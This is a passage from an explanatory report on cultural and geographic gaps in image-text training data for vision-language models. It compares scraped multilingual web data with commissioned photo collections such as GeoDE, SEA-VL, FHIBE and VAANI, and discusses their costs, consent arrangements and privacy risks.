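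English-only training gave the worst ImageNet score here but the best one in *No Filter*. The size of the pool probably explains the difference. Only 16 million English pairs were left after filtering, so the model saw each one eight times, and adding good pairs in other languages helped. Google's collection has billions of English pairs, so a model trained on it has enough. Training only on English may therefore make less sense for a university group with a small dataset than for a large company, even if the group cares only about ImageNet.

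Some information may also be missing from captions in every language. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines reporting bias, people's habit of not mentioning what seems obvious or irrelevant. The paper retested the multilingual model on reasoning tasks, where it did worse than a CLIP model of the same size trained on LAION's English captions. The paper concludes that speakers of all languages omit the information these tasks require. That is plausible, but LAION's English corpora have between 400 million and 2 billion pairs, many times more than the selections in the table, so the difference in scores could instead reflect the amount of data.

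### What 100 billion pairs add

If unusual pictures are rare on the web, a bigger crawl should contain more of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 billion pairs, ten times as many as the largest datasets previously reported. They removed harmful images and personal information but applied no quality or language filter. For comparison, they drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, so training went through the 10-billion-pair sample about ten times and the full dataset once.

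The table shows error rates for the largest model.

| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the object | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| COCO, finding the right caption | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Average of 15 Western-oriented tests | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Landmarks, naming the place | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 50.2% | 47.6% |
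| Dollar Street, guessing the country | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Average of six cultural diversity tests | 41.8% | 39.5% |

The extra 90 billion pairs did not raise the average score on Western-oriented tests, but they raised the average on cultural tests by about 2 points. As in *No Filter*, models improved most at guessing the country and only a little at naming household objects.

A weakness of *No Filter* is that its worldwide models probably saw more distinct pictures as well as more languages, since English pairs are only part of the worldwide set. In the runs by Wang and colleagues with a model of similar size, going from 1 billion to 10 billion distinct pairs cut errors by 0.2 points on Dollar Street and 4 points on landmarks. The extra pictures could therefore account for some of the landmark gain in *No Filter*, but probably for little of the gain on household objects.

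The paper also reports that scaling to 100 billion pairs reduces differences in accuracy between groups. That claim is fair for GeoDE's regions, where the gap shrank for all three sizes of model, but hard to defend for income. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs changed the gap between the richest and poorest homes only from 33.0 to 32.1 points in the largest model and from 29.8 to 30.4 in the middle one.

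Quality filtering works against the benefits of scale, since the CLIP filter raised the average error on the same cultural tests. On Dollar Street, the filter did more harm to recognition in the richest homes, where the error rate rose from 34.3% to 37.8%, than in the poorest, where it rose from 67.0% to 67.9%. A different filter raised the average cultural error even more than CLIP did, but lowered Dollar Street errors for both income groups.

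### Can a model do well on both kinds of test?

Pouget and colleagues propose training on worldwide data first and finishing with a short period on English-only data. They tested this with translated captions for the first five-sixths of training and English-only data for the rest. The model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, practically the same as a model trained only on English data. On landmarks, it scored 45.9%, compared with 43.8% for the English-only model. This improvement was a little over a third of the gain from training on worldwide data throughout.

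The reverse order worked less well. A model trained first on English data and then on worldwide data reached 46.2% on landmarks but only 68.5% on ImageNet.

Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training worked at least as well. An equal mix of the English and worldwide sets scored 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks, keeping most of the gain while losing less than a point of ImageNet accuracy. But mixing requires training a new model, whereas if a worldwide model already exists, 50,000 steps of English fine-tuning are often enough, which is less than a twelfth of the training. The landmark test has only 1,542 images, so a difference of 2 points is about 30 images. These figures don't cover household objects.

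The same compromise appears in later models. Chuang and colleagues note that SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP, was trained on 90% English data. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the new model outperforms SigLIP on most geographically diverse tests, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the mix of languages.

Chuang and colleagues argue that the trade-off comes from training models that are too small for too short a time. Unless training is extended, adding other languages reduces the amount of English the model sees, so they used 2.3 times as many training examples to keep that amount constant. ImageNet accuracy still fell from 79.5% to 78.8% with a model as large as OpenAI's biggest CLIP, but it rose with a larger model.

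| Training data, larger model | Pairs processed | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since only the data differ. Using worldwide data lowered the ImageNet score by less than a point and raised the landmarks score by 13 points. With more than twice the training, the worldwide model beat the English one on all three tests. The trade-off therefore depends largely on money. A company can avoid it by training a larger model for longer, while a group working with a dataset the size of CC3M still has to choose between English and worldwide data.

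The Dollar Street score didn't change when the training data went from English to worldwide, although the paper reports that the switch significantly improved results on these diversity tests. Its Dollar Street scores are much lower than those in *No Filter*, presumably because the two teams set up the test differently. In both papers, though, captions in their original languages help a great deal with landmarks but hardly at all with household objects.

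English category names may be part of the reason. Another likely reason is that people in most countries photograph their landmarks and write about them online in their own languages, so removing the English filter brings those pages back. Removing it adds few pictures of household toilets or cooking fires, because few people publish captioned pictures of them in any language.

### Translation is no substitute for local pages

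In *WAON*, Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of translating in the opposite direction. They collected 155 million image-caption pairs from Japanese web pages, then fine-tuned a multilingual SigLIP 2 model and tested it on 374 Japanese subjects, including animals, food, buildings and festivals.

Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 87.8% to 95.1%. When the team instead used LAION's English captions translated into Japanese, accuracy fell to 76.8%. In further tests, they matched the amount of data, the filtering and the length of training, and concluded that the difference was mainly due to where the pairs came from. The test images came from Google searches for the subjects' names, so they may resemble pictures on Japanese websites more than everyday scenes in Japan. That could exaggerate the gain, but it wouldn't easily explain why the translated captions lowered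 accuracy so much.

This fits the results from the 128-million-pair pool. A caption from a Japanese page is useful even after translation into English, because someone in Japan probably chose the picture that goes with it. Translating an English caption into Japanese, as in the translated versions of CC3M, leaves the picture from the English page unchanged.

Japan is also a favourable case, since Japanese accounts for 8.8% of the 100 billion pairs that Wang and colleagues collected. English accounts for 35.4%, Hindi for 0.27%, Bengali for 0.11%, Swahili for 0.046% and Maori for 0.001%. That is about 35 billion English pairs, 46 million Swahili pairs and 1 million Maori pairs, or more than 750 English pairs for every Swahili one. These figures rely on the language each web page declares, which is sometimes wrong, but only an enormous error could close gaps this large. The scarcity of Swahili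 pages may be why worldwide training didn't help with MaRVL's Swahili photographs.

Wang and colleagues raised each of seven rare languages to 1% of the training examples. For Swahili, the error rate in finding the right caption fell from 79.5% to 65.8%, with almost no loss in the common languages. The average error on the cultural tests fell by only 0.7 points, and with the smaller datasets it rose slightly.

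Swahili pairs made up 1% of the 100 billion training examples, with each pair used about 22 times. This repetition trains the model more on Swahili words, but it adds no new pictures, so the Swahili data still comes only from people who publish in Swahili on the open web.

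## Collecting images from people the web misses

When nobody has posted photos of a region's charcoal stoves or village markets online, dataset builders have to send a photographer or pay residents to take them. Gapminder's photographers visited homes for Dollar Street, but most later projects have recruited people through an app or a website, which is cheaper and reaches a different group.

### Paying for pictures of dustbins

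Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected 61,940 photographs for *GeoDE*, showing 40 kinds of object, including stoves, spices, fences and dustbins. They hired Appen, a company that recruits people for small online tasks. More than 4,500 workers took the pictures, in roughly equal numbers from Africa, Latin America, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia.

Each worker received the name of an object and uploaded up to three new photographs, each showing a different example of it. This method collects photographs of things few people would post without being asked, such as their dustbin.

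But the instructions had side effects. They required a well-lit scene, so GeoDE probably contains few of the dark rooms that Gustafson and colleagues linked to CLIP's mistakes on photos from poor homes. Workers also sent too few photos of stoves until the team defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". Someone who cooks on charcoal could reasonably think this definition excluded their stove.

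To compare GeoDE with scraped images, the team trained a classifier to tell GeoDE photographs from those in GeoYFCC, a set of Flickr pictures chosen for geographic variety. It was right 96.3% of the time, but accuracy was almost as high, at 96.1%, for telling GeoDE from Dollar Street, which wasn't scraped either. The datasets contain different objects and regions, which could explain much of this accuracy. When the team compared pictures of the same object from the same region, GeoDE still looked quite different from the Flickr pictures and closer to Dollar Street.

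### What 30,000 new photographs add

Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested GeoDE as training data. They took 38,353 ImageNet pictures of the same objects and replaced 29,820 of them, one for one, with GeoDE photographs. They retrained only the last layer of an image model on each set.

| Test | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% |
| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% |
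| GeoDE, all regions | 66.9% | 87.8% |
| Dollar Street, 13 objects | 60% | 69% |

Accuracy rose by 20 points even for Europe, which ImageNet already covers well. Much of the gain must therefore come from learning what GeoDE's photographs look like, with one well-lit object in the foreground. The rest seems to be geographic, since accuracy for Africa rose by 24 points, narrowing its gap with Europe from 7.2 points to 3.3.

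The Dollar Street result is better evidence because different people took those pictures under different rules. The 9-point gain shrinks if each of the 13 objects counts equally, with accuracy rising from 67% to 74%. Accuracy on stoves fell from 89% to 85%. GeoDE's definition of a stove may explain this, though a change of this size for one object could have other causes.

At GeoDE's price of $1.08 per image, those 29,820 photographs cost about $32,000. That is good value for fine-tuning if the new photographs resemble the ones the model will be used on. In another experiment, the team needed 3,000 GeoDE images to match the results of 250 Dollar Street images on Dollar Street. When the test was on GeoDE, all 4,788 available Dollar Street images did worse than 250 GeoDE images.

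### Crowdsourcing, crawling or generating

Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, tried three ways of getting culturally relevant pictures of Southeast Asia for the SEA-VL dataset. They asked volunteers for their own photographs, searched existing web corpora, and generated images with models.

| Method | Yield | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing | About 10,000 images, 8,018 accepted | 85 days | At least 89% relevant |
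| Filtering web corpora | About 1.27 million images | 4 days | About 85% relevant |
| Generation | Samples for testing only | Not reported | Best model below 1.5 out of 3 for correctness |

The team reports how much time the work took, but not what it cost. About a fifth of the volunteers' images either failed the checks or hadn't yet received enough reviews.

Crawling worked very well for the effort it took. The team started with pictures from two existing tests of Southeast Asian culture and kept web images that a model judged very similar to them. This reduced nearly 1.3 billion images in LAION and COYO, another web corpus, to 1.72 million, and removing near-duplicates left 1.27 million. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of crawled images as about 495,000.) The near-duplicate step may have removed too many images, because human judges agreed with only 49% of a sample of the program's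 top matches.

This method can find only images that are already online, and it favours things that look distinctively Southeast Asian. The guidelines for judging the volunteers' photographs accept pad thai and batik but exclude a typical modern house or an ordinary chair. Those exclusions make sense for a cultural dataset, but a model also needs to recognise the ordinary chairs in a Laotian kitchen.

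The team ran the same filter on CC3M, and 3,590 of its roughly 3 million images passed. The paper therefore lists CC3M as 0.12% Southeast Asian, although the region has about 8% of the world's people. The true share is higher, because human judges also found many relevant images just below the cutoff. Applying the share they judged relevant in each score band gives an estimate of about 17,800 images, or 0.6%. The judges didn't check the other 99% of the corpus, where even a small fraction of relevant images would add thousands more.

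Generated images did worst. The prompts named a local dish, landmark or tradition, and judges gave each image 1 point if it was irrelevant and 3 if it was correct. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the best of the four models, averaged 1.42 for food and 1.38 for traditions, while real photographs scored close to 3. The newest of these models dates from January 2025, and current ones may do much better. But someone would still have to check their images against real photographs, which are scarce for the places that web datasets leave out.

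Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend filtered crawls for training and crowdsourced photographs for difficult tests. They didn't train a model on SEA-VL, so they can't say how much either kind of image would help.

### Photographs of people, with their consent

GeoDE and SEA-VL avoid showing identifiable people, so they can't test whether a model treats some people differently from others. Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) for that purpose. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who signed a consent form and received at least their local minimum wage. According to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*, the dataset covers 81 countries and territories.

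FHIBE's participants reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, whereas PHASE's workers had to guess such traits from cropped photographs. Tests with FHIBE found models that inferred gender from hairstyle and associated African ancestry with rural settings, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025).

Sony forbids developers to train models on FHIBE, except to build tools that detect or reduce bias. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader explains that her team didn't want anyone using the personal details to build race or gender classifiers.

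Participants can withdraw at any time. Sony then publishes a new version of the dataset without their pictures and tells users to delete the old one. The consent form warns participants that withdrawal can't undo anything others have already built from the images.

### The price of another CC3M

FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to $74 per image, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved. GeoDE's figure of $1.08 per image also leaves out researchers' time.

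Matching CC3M's 3.3 million images at GeoDE's price would cost

$$3.3\text{ million} \times \$1.08 \approx \$3.6\text{ million}$$

| Dataset | Images | Size relative to CC3M | Cost per image | Cost of 3.3 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE | 61,940 | 1.9% | $1.08 | $3.6 million |
| FHIBE | 10,318 | 0.3% | $30 | $99 million |
| SEA-VL, crowdsourced part | 8,018 | 0.2% | Not reported | |

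FHIBE costs much more than GeoDE partly because its price includes detailed outlines of bodies and faces, which aren't needed to train a captioning model. GeoDE's price underestimates the cost of replacing CC3M, because its photographs are labeled with an object's name but have no captions. A replacement would also need to cover thousands of subjects instead of GeoDE's 40, and recruiting might get harder once the easiest people to reach had taken part.

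A large AI company could easily afford a corpus of CC3M's size, even at several times $3.6 million. Matching LAION-400M would cost at least $430 million, and matching the 5 billion pairs of LAION-5B would cost more than $5 billion. But new photographs could be added to the scraped ones instead of replacing them. Four million, equivalent to 1% of LAION-400M, would cost $4.3 million at GeoDE's price. Wang and colleagues got useful gains in Swahili by raising its share of training examples to 1%, using only pairs that were already on the web.

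Nobody seems to have trained a CLIP-style model on such a mixture. So far, the evidence supports using small commissioned sets for testing and, in GeoDE's case, for fine-tuning. Xiang hopes that training will come to need less data while ethical collection grows, until ethically collected data is enough to train on.

### A phone, an account and some English

These projects mostly reach people who are online but don't publish, so people without internet access remain outside.

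Ramaswamy and colleagues chose countries partly because Appen already had workers there. Most of the African photographs come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, which have some of the continent's largest economies. A fish seller on Lake Victoria would have needed a smartphone, a data connection and an Appen account to take part.

FHIBE's requirements are stricter. Participants had to pass a short English test and use a device with a camera of at least 8 megapixels. Sony also excluded children and residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states, including California. The outside companies that recruited participants struggled to meet Sony's diversity targets even for annotators, and Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* that Sony relaxed those targets to a "best effort".

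Cahyawijaya and colleagues found volunteers for SEA-VL through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts. Volunteers earned points towards co-authorship, with twice as many for a picture from Laos or Myanmar as for one from Singapore. The dataset still has 1,542 accepted images from Singapore and only 586 from Myanmar, which has nine times as many people. It has 12 from Timor-Leste. The team concludes that it would ideally have representatives in each country who could travel to rural areas, but that this would take a lot of money and staff.

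### Going there in person

A few projects in India have collected images from people the web misses. For *What's Not on the Plate?* (2025), Gogoi, Joshi and colleagues worked with 338 rural women from ten language communities, many of whom had never done paid digital work. Local coordinators recruited them, and each woman documented a few family recipes with photographs and recordings in her own language. The women used an app that needed an internet connection only for the final upload.

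The project collected 1,060 recipes with 11,398 images and paid 750 rupees (about $9) per recipe. That is around 80 US cents per image, not counting the coordinators, though many of the images show successive steps of one dish. Some women didn't believe at first that anyone would pay for recipes. The team also struggled to set a fair rate, because a dish might take a few minutes or begin with foraging at dawn.

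*VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection from 165 Indian districts, with 289,838 new photographs and 158,441 speakers. Coordinators travelled to the speakers, showed them pictures on a phone and recorded what they said. This allowed people who could not have contributed alt text to take part, including those who can't read or write and speakers of languages with no written form.

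A contractor, rather than the speakers, took VAANI's photographs, following a list of local topics and rules that excluded people and privately owned objects. VAANI can therefore add descriptions from people the web misses, but not pictures of them or their belongings. The pictures are also 640 by 400 pixels, just too small for CC3M's size filter. Only 6.5% of the recorded speech has been transcribed so far, so most of it isn't ready for training on image-text pairs.

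For *Predicting household socioeconomic position in Mozambique using satellite and household imagery* (2024), Milà, Matsena and colleagues drew households at random from a local census in southern Mozambique, with equal numbers from each quarter of the wealth range. Field workers with tablets then photographed features such as the roof, stove and water source in 975 of these households. Residents didn't need a phone, and they could refuse any photograph. Because the sample came from a census, it didn't depend on who was online or who volunteered.

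Kitchens were the hardest to photograph, because some were outdoors or had no walls and the field workers weren't sure what counted as a kitchen. GeoDE's team had the same trouble with stoves. A category that seems obvious to the person writing the instructions may not fit the homes the project most wants to include.

A project can reach nearly everyone if it pays for enough field staff. In Honduras, local workers made a photographic census of 176 villages that covered 93% of residents aged 12 and over, or 30,422 people, according to *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025). The project, which studied social behaviour, needed more than 100 trained workers and four field offices to run its censuses and surveys.

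The largest of these collections come from China. *From Drone Imagery to Livability Mapping* (2025) describes training village officials to photograph 1,766 villages at low cost. *Beyond surveys* (2025) uses about 1.85 million village street pictures from 30,667 townships, which is more than half the number of images in CC3M. Collecting that many rural images is therefore feasible, at least for a state with officials in every village. But villagers may find it harder to refuse an official than to turn down a request made through an app.

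Community groups can also help people understand what they are agreeing to. For World Wide Dishes, a dataset of food from around the world, local "community ambassadors" rewrote the consent process in familiar terms and helped contributors with image licences, according to *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025). Community members immediately asked for WhatsApp groups, so they were evidently comfortable sharing things online where crawlers can't reach.

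### What a photograph of a roof gives away

Some people may be better off missing from these datasets. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) repeats one of the reasons the artist Mimi Onuoha gives for why certain datasets don't exist: "there are advantages to nonexistence".

Surveillance is the most obvious danger. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) warns that any improvement in face recognition can make it more useful for oppression. Black and Hispanic Americans would be harmed more, because police photograph them disproportionately often. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that several "diverse" face datasets support a technology that can easily harm the groups they include. FHIBE's terms forbid using it to evaluate law-enforcement tools, but users could ignore them.

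Pictures of people's belongings are revealing even when the collector leaves out faces, as GeoDE does. Milà and colleagues photographed roofs and stoves to estimate each household's wealth. *Beyond surveys* used its street pictures to map rural household wealth across China. An aid programme could use such estimates to find families who need help, one of the uses Milà and colleagues propose, but a lender could also use them to deny those families loans.

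Asking each household for consent doesn't fully protect those that refuse. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that data about some people gives the data's owner power over others like them. If most of a village agrees to be photographed, a model can learn from the photographs what poverty looks like there, and it can then be used to judge whether a family that refused is poor.

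Other critics argue that the promise of better service has often been an excuse for intrusive data collection. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) says that such collection routinely makes the most vulnerable communities "hypervisible", and *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) adds that outsiders then make decisions for these communities.

These are good reasons to be careful about what a project photographs and who gets the pictures. They are weaker reasons for leaving a community out altogether, because absence from a commissioned dataset doesn't keep people out of scraped ones. The visiting photographer can still sell a picture of the fish seller to a stock agency. Companies can also use a model on people its training data barely covers, and the model may make more mistakes about them. *QUINTA* (2025) makes the related point that including a group can correct misconceptions that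 arose from its absence.

There seems to be no survey of what offline communities want. Their answers would probably depend on how the images were used. A woman might be happy for a model to recognise the stove in her photograph but object to it estimating her income from the same photograph.

### Who decides how the pictures are used

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) address this for Indigenous peoples. According to the University of Cambridge's *CARE principles*, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have the authority to control it. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* extends that authority to data about their lands and resources. A community could therefore have a say over photographs of a sacred site, even ones that show no people.

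*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) acknowledges a conflict between such rights and the push for open data and machine learning. The datasets in this section show how hard it is to satisfy both. VAANI and SEA-VL have open licences that let anyone, including companies, reuse the images, so a community that later changed its mind couldn't stop the reuse. FHIBE gives individuals, but not groups, a right to withdraw. *Unraveling the Interconnected Axes of Heterogeneity in Machine Learning* (2023) warns that communities who share data to be represented can end up with no control over the models.

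A community could instead keep the images itself and approve each use. It could charge developers to train models on photos of its kitchens, or let them use the photos only for testing, much as Sony does with FHIBE. Researchers would find such a dataset slower to use and harder to combine with others, and developers in a hurry might go back to scraping. A test-only licence would also have a drawback for the community, because a developer who found that a model failed on photos of local stoves would still need other pictures to fix it.
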